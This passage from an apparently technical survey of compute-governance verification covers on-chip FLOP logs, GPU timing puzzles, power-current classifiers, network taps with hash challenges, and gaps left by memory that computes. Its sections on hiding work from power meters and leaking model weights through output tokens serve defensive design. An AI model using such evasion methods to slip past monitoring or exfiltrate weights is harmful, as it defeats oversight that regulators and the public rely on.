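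An operator could try to hide work by saving a half-trained model and later loading it disguised as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm the data have a legitimate origin, for instance that people wrote them, or that the system could accept only data whose hash someone had registered months before. If every run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be registered three months ahead, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs and about 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could still enter, but the interlock would record the total.

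The log takes up about 30 MB for a million accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. But accelerators running mixture-of-experts models also send many small messages. A message with the data for one token in a layer 8,192 numbers wide takes up 16 KB, so a 30 MB log would be about 1,800 times as large. Large clusters would need shorter logs, and Petrie and Aarne mention that intermediate machines could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators. The logs also leave out accelerators that never pass on their results, such as those generating training examples that the developer rejects.

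Because the interlock attaches the log, the method doesn't need the host to take part and also works for transfers that a GPU starts itself. Memory that does arithmetic, such as HBM-PIM, affects the local counts that the method starts from. GPU performance counters would miss this arithmetic, while an estimate based on power use would include it approximately. A scan of the GPU's kernels could include HBM-PIM operations if the scanner could recognise which memory reads trigger a multiplication.

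Petrie and Aarne mention HBM-PIM as a promising place for the guarantee processor's own logic, because it has direct access to the weights. They don't discuss it as a place where work might go uncounted, but they do require switches that add up gradients to become flexHEG devices as well. By the same reasoning, a memory device that performs computation would get its own session number and FLOP count. This conclusion combines two separate literatures, computer architecture and compute governance.

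### Puzzles for a GPU that nobody trusts

The designs so far all need a trustworthy component in or near the accelerator. Monfared and colleagues tried to do without one. In their set-up, the verifier's computer sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and measures how long a correct answer takes. The answer arrives later if other work is using the same parts of the GPU. The researchers tested four kinds of puzzle on two NVIDIA GPUs, the small T4 and the H100, with and without language models running alongside.

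The sequential puzzle has the GPU square a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so more cores can't speed up a single chain. On the T4, the time for 256 parallel chains was very consistent and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. It changed mainly when other work competed for the GPU's general-purpose cores.

In the memory-hard puzzle, the GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a set value. It can only do this by trial and error, and every thread needs 1 MB of memory for its attempts. The solving time depends partly on luck, so the verifier needs many samples. On the T4, a language model using 2 GB of memory caused a moderate delay, and a model using 9 GB caused a longer delay.

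Matrix multiplication tests the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The H100 had to multiply matrices 32,768 numbers wide. The verifier can check the product by multiplying the matrices by a few random vectors, which takes roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the calculation. Running larger language models on the same GPU delayed the answers more.

For the residency test, the H100 stored 60 GB of random data in its memory. At unpredictable times, no more than two minutes apart, it had to compute a hash that depended on the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much of the GPU's memory that some of the random data had to move to the host, causing a clearly visible delay.

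The sequential, memory-hard and matrix puzzles ran continuously, which increased power use and slowed the language models. The residency test had almost no effect on power use or speed, but it permanently occupies most of the GPU's memory, which a large model would need. It is therefore best suited to a GPU that should be idle or running only a small model.

The puzzles can't identify the work that causes a delay, which could be training, inference or a physics simulation. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for an alarm and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They also propose recognising the GPU model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this can't distinguish two chips of the same model. An operator could therefore answer the puzzles on an undeclared H100 while the declared one trained a model.

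The delays come from competition for the hardware, so they should occur no matter which component launched the other work. Monfared and colleagues did not test computing memory. Processors next to the memory banks would compete with the GPU for access to the data, which might slow the memory-hard puzzle and the residency test but leave the other two unaffected. A large model takes up space in the HBM regardless of where the arithmetic happens, and the residency test should detect that.

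### How long deployment would take

Ansari cites a January 2024 paper in which Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years until enough chips in use had them. Even if the firms had started immediately, they would not have reached that point until some time between mid-2029 and early 2032.

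Petrie and Aarne's own estimate, from April 2025, is similar. Adding new circuits to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years, and the older generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. They wanted flexHEG to be ready by 2027 because of the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade, so they favour parts that fit existing servers. They think deployment could take 2 to 4 years if these parts are easy to integrate.

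Little working hardware exists so far. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures power use from outside the accelerator, a much easier task than inspecting its instructions and data. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a research topic and cited Barnett and colleagues on the lack of functional prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), published the same month, also describes flexHEG as a proposal, mainly for new chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that the unsolved problems include protecting against state-level attackers and supporting a variety of chips and network layouts.

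Older chips without these protections would stay in use, but their share of total computing power would shrink quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3-fold per year. At that rate, the chips in use today would make up less than 4% of the total after four years. However, about 1,000 A100s running at peak speed could still reach the EU threshold within a year.

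## Monitoring power lines and network links outside the chip

A monitor can also be placed outside the accelerator, on the cables that carry its power or data. The verifier can then own both the sensor and the path used to read it, and may not need the chipmaker's cooperation.

An operation draws power regardless of which component started it, so a sensor on a power cable registers a persistent kernel just as it registers thousands of separate launches. The sensor measures all the power that its cable supplies, and only that power. On a GPU card's cable, it would register arithmetic inside the card's HBM, since the memory stacks get their power from the card, but not arithmetic in memory modules on the server's main board.

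A **network tap** copies or hashes the traffic on a link without disrupting it. Taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world capture what enters and leaves, regardless of how the machines inside start their work or whether a GPU or a memory chip does the arithmetic.

### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the auxiliary power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 card and recorded the current in five-second traces, at 10 million readings per second. The probe responds to changes in the current but not to its steady level, so it cannot measure total energy.

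The dataset contains ten recordings of each of 93 workloads, 930 in all. Sixty-eight of the workloads are AI workloads, with inference and three kinds of training run on each of 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The three kinds of training are full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small number of added weights; and gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each optimiser update. The other 25 workloads were not AI models, and included sorting, Fourier transforms, copying data, plain matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

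The classifier works in two stages, like Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features, of which 22 describe how the signal is spread over different frequencies and eight describe how it changes over time. On language models it had not seen, its accuracy was 97% and its macro-F1 score was 0.955. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the three classes (training, inference and non-AI work). It is a useful check here because 510 of the 930 traces are training, so a classifier that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time.

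Training is recognisable mainly by its optimiser update, a phase that inference lacks. The GPU's current stays high and fairly even during the forward and backward passes, then dips during the update, which does so little arithmetic per byte that the GPU mostly waits for data.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 2-byte numbers, an Adam update reads or writes seven numbers per weight, or 112 GB in total. This takes at least 56 milliseconds on an A100. The forward and backward passes on eight texts of 512 tokens, the usual batch in the experiment, take at least 630 milliseconds. The current would therefore dip during the update, for about a twelfth of each step.

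A dip of this length is slow by electronic standards. Almost all the signal from AI workloads was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still 94.6% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a verifier could use a much simpler recorder. The low frequencies also make the method of launching kernels less likely to matter. The current may drop in the gaps between kernels, but these gaps normally last only microseconds and should mostly affect higher frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp report no test with persistent kernels.

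When they disguised training as inference, detection became less reliable for some methods, and every method slowed the training down.

All the traces come from one GPU. In a large run, GPUs also exchange gradients, and a sensor on a rack's supply would measure the combined power draw of many GPUs. Every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a step in a larger run could take longer than five seconds. The inference recordings contained only forward passes similar to prefill, with no token-by-token decoding, so it is unclear how the classifier would label an ordinary chatbot. Even a correct label identifies only the class of work. Two companies that fine-tune the same model on different data might produce nearly the same trace.

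### How much work a power reading can hide

Total energy looks like a natural measure for the legal thresholds, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

The energy used per operation varies. In measurements on an A100, 8-bit arithmetic on zeros used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to make many transistors switch used 19.5 picojoules. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to amounts of work that differ by a factor of about 25.

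Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran, and in which number format. The operator can still save energy by running this work on numbers that cost little and by keeping the chip's idle power low. It can then spend the saved energy on hidden work, and the meter's total will still look like an honest run. Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. The most that fits within both limits is

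β = min [ (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP / F) / r_hidden , (1 − h) × γ ]

Here β is the hidden work as a fraction of everything the chip could do in the declared format, and h is the fraction of that capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation lies between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty about the power used for anything other than arithmetic, F is the chip's peak speed, and γ is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden format.

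For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on an A100, r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10 and r_hidden is 0.51. ΔP is 41 watts and γ is 2. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip, both limits are 1.16. In this worst case, the meter could not rule out 16% more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it spent the whole period on declared-format arithmetic.

The worst case assumes that the operator achieves every saving at once and that the hidden work multiplies zeros, which produces nothing useful. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work used 41% of the chip's capacity. If 10,000 A100s could do the same for a year, they would perform about 4 × 10^25 hidden operations, four times the EU threshold. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their result to whole data centres,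 where the operator could also choose how to spread the work over many chips.

More information lowers the worst case considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work (β) |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two real model layers | 0.071 |
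| Also that the chip was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 |

The result in the second row is hard to achieve in practice. The energy per operation depends on the voltage, which changes with the clock speed, so the verifier has to know how fast the operator's chip ran. No method for this is ready to deploy, and without one β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency. The result in the third row depends on an assumption about what the operator wants to do, which the verifier cannot confirm with any meter.

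The experiment also took its energy readings from the GPU's own counter. A meter on the power feed would include losses in the power supply and the cooling, which would add uncertainty. The declared work was large matrix multiplications, where moving data takes little energy. For work limited by memory, such as generating text for a few users, the energy per operation would probably vary more.

### Taps between accelerators

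Network traffic contains more specific information than a power curve because it includes the numbers that the machines exchange. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya compares taps inside a data centre with taps at its boundary.

Inside a data centre, accelerators exchange gradients and other intermediate results. If they use optical fibre, a passive splitter can divert 5% or 10% of the light to the verifier's equipment. The splitter is made of fused glass fibres, has no electronics, and only slightly weakens the signal on the live link. Some short links use a cheaper type of fibre that tolerates too little loss for a splitter, so the operator would have to replace their transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light.

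The main problem is the volume of traffic. A typical cluster unit with 256 H100 GPUs can exchange up to 204.8 Tbit/s with other units, far more than anyone could store. Cankaya therefore proposes to put splitters on every link between units and sample the traffic at random. An optical switch connects one of 256 links at a time to a recorder, which processes about 20 Gbit/s, or 0.01% of the possible traffic. The operator doesn't know which link is being recorded at any moment.

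Even such a small sample can be informative, because a gradient depends on the model's weights and a whole batch of training data, so practically no other calculation would produce the same numbers. The operator would label each transfer with the job, the training step and the layer. The verifier could then have the step labeled on the sampled transfer recomputed and compare the result with the sample.

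Cankaya estimates that the equipment for one unit would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. Taps further down the cluster cost more, partly because of the new transceivers. The estimates for all optical taps inside a data centre range from 0.2% to 1.5% of its total cost. These include taps on the links to storage, which would cost 0.3% to 0.5% and could record when a program loads a model or saves a partly trained one.

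Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect the GPUs within many racks. In NVIDIA's NVL72, 72 GPUs exchange data over copper, and larger racks are planned. Tapping these links would require changing the switches or the chips that refresh the signal, which would take the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation. Google's TPU pods leave a bigger gap in monitoring because they can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending any training traffic past a tap between pods.

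### From a packet to a recomputed answer

Far less data crosses the boundary of a data centre than can move between units inside it. Cankaya calculates that the same 256-GPU unit could generate 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it formatting, this is 0.77 Gbit/s, less than 1/200,000 of the traffic the unit could exchange with other units. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gbit/s. Even if traffic were 100 times as high, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre.

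Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out how such a tap could serve a verifier that must not see the operator's data. They concentrate on data centres that answer requests to language models:

1. A device on each outside link overwrites packet-header fields in which the operator could hide messages. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
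2. The device computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
3. It sends the hashes to the verifier. This commits the operator to the original data, because it cannot find different data with the same hash later.
4. The operator stores the data, with a list of the inputs and outputs that each hash covers.
5. The verifier chooses some hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
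6. Computers in a secure facility check that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the result with the output that left the data centre.

For example, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each carrying one token, and the model gives two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash, the operator has to deliver both requests, and the facility recomputes both answers.

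Neither the operator nor the verifier has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Some header fields need random values. For these, each party commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two numbers so that neither party can choose the result.

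As with Shavit's chip inspections, a small random sample is enough. If 1% of the groups could not be explained by declared work, 459 random challenges would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. An operator that expects a severe penalty if caught has good reason not to take this risk, even if the verifier recomputes only a tiny part of the traffic.

Storage takes up more room than the tap. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second and send every token in its own 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes per year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) on hard drives costing around €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the stored data is repeated formatting, which software could leave out and reconstruct later.

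One hash per packet would also reveal too much, because the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one was sent. Hashing packets in groups of 100 leaves too many combinations to guess.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the secure facility could work, inside the operator's premises but cut off from other networks. Each party brings its own computers, which receive the same data and compare their conclusions before any result leaves. A check can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the recomputed output differs, the declaration may be false or there may be a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the two parties' computers disagree, no result leaves and the parties also have to investigate.

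These investigations could become a weak point. One reader of the version Cankaya posted on the forum LessWrong argued in a comment that the rate of false alarms limits how confidently anyone can blame the operator, whatever procedure the parties agree on. Cankaya's paper calls for tests before deployment to find typical false alarms and their causes.

The tap system is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, while their example data centre would send about 320 Gbit/s. They note that existing devices, such as those in financial trading networks, hash, clean and delay traffic at 100 Gbit/s or more. However, nobody has yet tested these functions together against a determined operator.

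### A limit on unexplained output

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) uses recomputation to limit how much information from hidden work could leave the data centre. The verifier checks how well a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs can predict the output, and doesn't have to find the hidden work itself. Only the part of the output that the calculation can't predict could carry a hidden message.

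If recomputation gives a token the probability p, the token contains −log₂ p bits of information that the permitted work does not explain. A token that recomputation predicts with certainty contains none. If two tokens are equally likely, the choice between them contains one bit, which the operator could use to send a 0 or a 1. If recomputation predicts 99 of every 100 tokens with certainty and leaves two equally likely options for the other, the operator can send at most 1 bit per 100 tokens, or 0.01 bits per token.

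Language models normally choose each token at random from several likely ones, which would leave a lot of room for hidden messages. The verifier can remove most of that room by requiring the operator to record the starting value of the random number generator, so that recomputing the output produces the same choices. Small differences remain because GPUs round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches.

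Cankaya and colleagues estimate that checked output can still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks it. They base this on results in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attackers who hide a model's weights in its answers.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs that together generate 2 million tokens per second. It has also secretly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them and wants to get the 16 GB of weights out.

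| Unexplained bits per token | Hidden data rate | Time for 16 GB of weights | Time for a 10 KB text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (no check) | 34 Mbit/s | 1 hour | 2 milliseconds |
| 0.1 | 200 kbit/s | 7 days | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.001 | 2 kbit/s | 2 years | 40 seconds |

At 0.1 bits per token, the 1,000 GPUs could still send out the 8-billion-parameter model in a week. At 0.001 bits, they would need two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A larger operator has more output to hide data in. At 0.1 bits per token and the same speed per GPU, 200,000 GPUs could send 40 Mbit/s of hidden data, enough for a 1 TB model in under three days. These figures assume that the GPUs serve users at full capacity and that the operator can hide data in every token.

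The limit applies wherever the hidden work ran, since its results have to leave through the same links. For the same reason, the verifier can't use it to learn which chips did the work, when they did it, or whether there was any. The main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that a short text gets through in less than a minute even at the lowest rate. Such a text can be as valuable as a model, for example if it describes a new training method.

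The best way to lower the limit is to make recomputation exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common inference software gives identical output if the conditions are the same, including which requests the GPU processed together. If the operator records these conditions, the verifier no longer has to tolerate mismatches, and the software doesn't have to run in a slower mode. The verifier would need either the same hardware or software that imitates that hardware's rounding.

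The operator could still send hidden data without using the tokens themselves. It could fake a hardware failure at a chosen point in an answer, but at a normal failure rate this would carry only about 1 kbit per day in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. It could also open and close connections in a pattern. Cankaya roughly estimates that a well-designed boundary tap would limit hidden data to 100 bits per second overall. At that rate, sending the 16 GB model would take 40 years instead of a week. He considers this limit one of the most important figures to test on real traffic.

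### Work whose results stay inside

A boundary tap can't detect work whose results never leave the data centre. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep using it there, or use it to improve a permitted product in small ways. The proposed device also doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because users' requests can contain almost anything. An outsider could therefore send instructions to a secret model inside and would need only a few bits sent back out.

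One reply is to account for the machines' time. If the declared work is verified and would have kept all the chips busy, they had no time for anything else. In the formula for power, β falls to zero when h reaches 1. Real programs rarely get close to that. Even the matrix multiplications that Kimpson and colleagues wrote for their tests reached only 79% of the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and a GPU generating text for a few users runs far below that speed. So the verifier would have to know how fast the declared work could have run, as well as how many operations it contained.

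Baker and colleagues discuss combining partial recomputation with power measurements for this purpose. They also describe how an operator might cheat by exaggerating its declared work. It could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or declare a large model whose answers a smaller one can predict. It could also submit a program with extra calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them when it runs the program. Baker and colleagues consider this last method the hardest to detect, because recomputation gives the same output either way.

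Network taps inside the data centre could also help detect a large hidden training run, because it would have to exchange gradients and save its weights somewhere. The taps would miss a run that fits inside a copper-connected rack or a single pod. Regular memory wipes, which are separate from network monitoring, could remove a hidden model between declared jobs.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing a data centre's workloads for compartmentalization, a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. The paper argues that a verifier could check for this property without learning the developer's secrets or stopping inference. The test would address hidden training even if the finished model never left the data centre. A secret model used only for inference would presumably pass.

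All the boundary methods also assume that data can leave only through the tapped links. But an operator controls its own building and could try to send data out by radio or through the power lines, or have someone carry it out on a drive. The verifier would need guards, sensors and inspections to prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues leave these measures out of their design.

Training across several data centres raises a similar problem because large amounts of gradient data must leave each building. Another reader of Cankaya's LessWrong post asked whether the system would require a ban on such training. The reader thought the training might still be possible if every data centre involved had taps and the hashes of data leaving one matched those of data arriving at another. The verifier would then treat the whole group as one data centre with a longer boundary.

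## What monitoring at one layer misses

The **coverage** of a monitoring point is the set of workloads that leave a usable signal there. A **coverage gap** is a workload of interest that leaves no usable signal. Which workloads are of interest depends on the rule being monitored. If the rule applies only to training, for example, a monitor's inability to detect inference is not a gap.

The case against relying on a single monitoring point has two premises and a conclusion:

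1. A monitor registers only work that leaves a signal at its monitoring point.
2. Some operations leave no signal at that point.
3. A monitor that uses only that point will therefore count too little, or mistake one kind of work for another.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but a verifier can know more than its monitor records. Chip-hours put an upper limit on the work a chip could have done, including work that left no trace. A verifier that knows the program can also calculate how much arithmetic it requires, whichever chip runs it.

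GPU counters miss computation done in memory, certainly in some cases and probably in others. When a UPMEM memory module runs a program for the host CPU, no GPU takes part, so GPU counters don't record the work. A GPU's FLOP counter presumably also misses the multiplications done inside HBM-PIM, but nobody seems to have published a test.

The claim that monitoring at one layer leads to undercounting is stronger than the claim that it leads to misclassification. A monitor that adds up only the operations it registers will undercount if it misses any. Missed operations don't necessarily cause misclassification, because a monitor can often recognise a pattern from part of the activity. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training from nine readings, none of which measured the links between GPUs.

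A monitor can also misclassify work that leaves a clear but unfamiliar signal. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. But when the recordings left out the idle GPU, the detector also flagged 99.97% of idle windows. A permitted job that did part of its arithmetic in memory might be flagged for the same reason. The operator would then face a false alarm, but the verifier would have no coverage gap.

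### Five workloads at six monitoring points

The table below assumes all readings can be trusted, which Monfared and colleagues doubt for current GPUs. "Seen" means the monitoring point detects the work and can indicate its kind or amount. "Partly" means it detects only some of the work, or only that something is running. M marks cells based on a measurement, and D marks cells inferred from the hardware's design.

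"Host software" means logs of launches, driver events and CPU processes. The processor counters are the GPU's own, including its telemetry. The memory controller's signal is a count of the commands it sends. A sensor on the GPU card's cable measures accelerator power. The table leaves out set-up, such as loading the program.

| Workload | Host software | Processor counters | Memory controller | Accelerator power | Whole-rack power | Boundary tap |
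|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-launched training | Seen: a command for every kernel or graph (M) | Seen: the GPU does the arithmetic (M) | Partly: data traffic, no arithmetic (D) | Seen: the current has a training pattern (M) | Partly: one total for many devices (D) | Unseen: gradients stay inside (D) |
| Persistent-kernel inference | Partly: one launch for the whole run (D) | Seen: the GPU does the arithmetic (D) | Partly: reads of weights and KV cache (D) | Partly: a load, but no classifier test (D) | Partly: a load (M) | Seen: requests and answers cross the link (D) |
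| Matrix-vector work in memory | Partly: a launch, not each operation (D) | Unseen: the arithmetic is next to the banks (D) | Partly: HBM-PIM's commands, not UPMEM's instructions (D) | Partly: only memory on the GPU card (D) | Partly: included in the total (D) | Partly: only answers that leave (D) |
| In-network reduction | Partly: the kernel that triggers it (D) | Partly: link traffic, not the additions (D) | Partly: reads of the gradients (D) | Unseen: the switch has its own supply (D) | Partly: if the switch is in the rack (D) | Unseen: the sums stay inside (D) |
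| CPU work | Seen: the operating system schedules it (D) | Unseen: the counters are in the GPU (D) | Partly: the CPU's data traffic (D) | Unseen: the CPU has its own supply (D) | Partly: included in the total (D) | Partly: only results that leave (D) |

Only four of the 30 cells rest on measurements, and none of those measurements matches its cell exactly. Yan and colleagues recorded the driver's commands for test kernels rather than a full training run. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry to recognise training on the GPU but didn't count FLOP. Gargiulo and Kulp identified the class of work from the current of just one H200. Siavashi and colleagues had a GPU launch its own work, but they metered one server rather than a rack.

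The row on memory again combines work from computer architecture and compute governance. The architecture papers don't cover what a verifier could record, and the governance literature hardly discusses memory that computes. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey is designed for such memory. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists proposals for activity reports, firmware licences, protected execution on the GPU and network taps, but none for memory.

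Persistent kernels mainly affect monitors that rely on host logs. Memory-side processing is harder to monitor. Host software, the memory controller and the rack meter all detect some trace of it, but none of them measures how much arithmetic it involved.

### Counting too little and counting twice

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If one fifth of this work, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, runs in memory, a counter in the processor records only 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The run exceeds the rescinded US order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 20%, but the recorded total is 4% below it.

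More generally, if a share s of a run's total computation T happens in memory, the processor counter reads (1 − s) × T. The reading falls below a threshold L when s exceeds 1 − L/T, which is 17% for the run above, 5% for a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and 50% for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. An undercount is therefore most likely to change the legal result for runs just above the threshold.

The Commission's definition seems to include work done in memory. It tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its formula for measuring hardware use covers "GPUs or other hardware units". The formula is

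C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of units, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each unit and U the average share of that speed in use. A developer who enters only its GPUs would leave out the memory.

The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.25 × 10^26, so the missing fifth would fit inside the margin. The margin exists because compute is difficult to estimate, especially before training ends, and it doesn't permit developers to leave out work they know about. But an auditor who found a difference this large could not tell from the number alone whether it came from an honest estimate or an uncounted component.

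Comparing the counter with the calculation from parameters and tokens would help, though the two can differ for other reasons. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results, called activations, and recalculating them later. If they recalculate all of them, each training step includes an extra forward pass, and the hardware does about eight FLOP per parameter and token instead of six. This raises the total in the example to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission excludes this repeated work from the legal total, but a counter in the GPU would include it.

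If one fifth of the larger total ran in memory, the GPU counter would read 1.28 × 10^26. That is only 7% above the correct legal figure of 1.2 × 10^26, because the two errors partly cancel. The counter can therefore closely match the declared total even when it misses some of the work.

Adding a second monitor can cause the opposite error. If a run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one fifth of that work happens in memory, software on the host can correctly estimate the total from the sizes of the matrices, while a counter on the memory device records 1.8 × 10^25. A regulator that adds the two figures counts the work in memory twice, gets 1.08 × 10^26, and wrongly concludes that the run crossed the threshold. To combine the figures correctly, the regulator has to know which device did the arithmetic behind each one. The session logs proposed for flexHEG address a similar problem between accelerators.

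An uncounted device can also pass its results to a counted one as ordinary data. If a memory module runs part of a model and the host copies the result to the GPU, the GPU's log records that result only as an input. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a broader version of this as an open problem, where extra compute enters through inputs that are supposedly training data.

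### Whether work in memory is large enough to matter

One objection is that computing memory is too slow to affect any legal total. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days requires an average of about 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The UPMEM system that Gómez-Luna and colleagues tested has 2,524 processors running at 425 MHz. If each completes one operation per clock cycle, the system performs at most 1.07 × 10^12 operations per second.

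| Device | Peak operations per second | Number needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Number needed for one fifth of 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPMEM system with about 20 modules | 1.07 × 10^12 | 10.8 million | 2.6 million |
| AiM chip | 1 × 10^12 | 11.6 million | 2.8 million |
| HBM-PIM with 4.92 TB/s of internal bandwidth | 4.9 × 10^12 | 2.4 million | 560,000 |
| A100 GPU | 3.12 × 10^14 | 37,000 | 8,900 |

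The HBM-PIM row is based on one FLOP per byte the memory can read internally. All the figures are for hardware running at peak speed for 100 days without a break, which no real system achieves. They overstate performance especially for UPMEM, whose processors need many instructions for a single floating-point operation. Even with these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 216 million UPMEM modules.

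For training, the objection is right about current hardware. If A100s with HBM-PIM memory ran at half their peak speed (the utilisation the European Commission assumes in one of its examples) and the memory computed at full speed throughout, the memory would do about 3% of the work. With H100s, which the Commission rates at 989 trillion FLOP/s, the share would be about 1%. To do a fifth of the work beside an H100, the memory would have to be about 25 times as fast as HBM-PIM. The one-fifth example above shows how the error arises, but no current hardware could produce an error of that size in a large training run.

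In practice the share would be even smaller, because the optimiser update is the main part of a training step that is suited to running in memory. If the whole update ran in memory during a step on a million tokens, a GPU counter would miss about two of every million operations.

In-network reduction leaves a similarly small gap. Even if each GPU processes only 1,000 tokens per step, the switches do less than 0.02% of the total computation.

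A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's recognises training mainly by the optimiser update, which takes only a tiny amount of arithmetic. Designers may one day move the update into memory to save time. That would hardly change the total FLOP count, but it might change the electrical current, and the classifier would need new tests on that hardware.

**Inference** is different because memory can do a large share of the computation even when it does only a small amount. An A100 generating text for one user does only about 2 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak, and HBM-PIM could take over almost all of this work. The FLOP counter would then register very little while the server kept answering requests.

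With many users in a batch, the GPU is better suited to the arithmetic involving the weights, but the memory could still handle attention. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, the weights require about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per new token. Attention over 32,000 earlier tokens adds about 8.4 × 10^10, or 37% of the total. With only 2,000 earlier tokens, it adds 4%. A GPU counter could therefore miss more than a third of the arithmetic at the longer length, but only on a fairly slow service, because HBM-PIM could do the attention for at most about 60 tokens per second.

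The absolute amounts of compute are still modest. If 100,000 GPUs had HBM-PIM memory and all of it computed at full speed for 100 days, it would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Moreover, that threshold applies to training compute, and Ansari notes that the governance literature has no comprehensive framework for compute used at inference time. A monitor that misses inference done in memory therefore has no coverage gap under most of today's rules.

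Synthetic data are an important exception. If a developer trains on model-generated data that are not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced them, including those for discarded samples. Suppose the developer keeps one of every ten samples and the generating model is as large as the one in training. Generating ten tokens takes 20 FLOP per parameter, and training once on the one token kept takes six. Inference, the work for which computing memory is most useful, therefore accounts for about 77% of the compute used to produce and train on these data. A monitor that counted only operations it had classified as training would miss all of this inference, wherever it ran.

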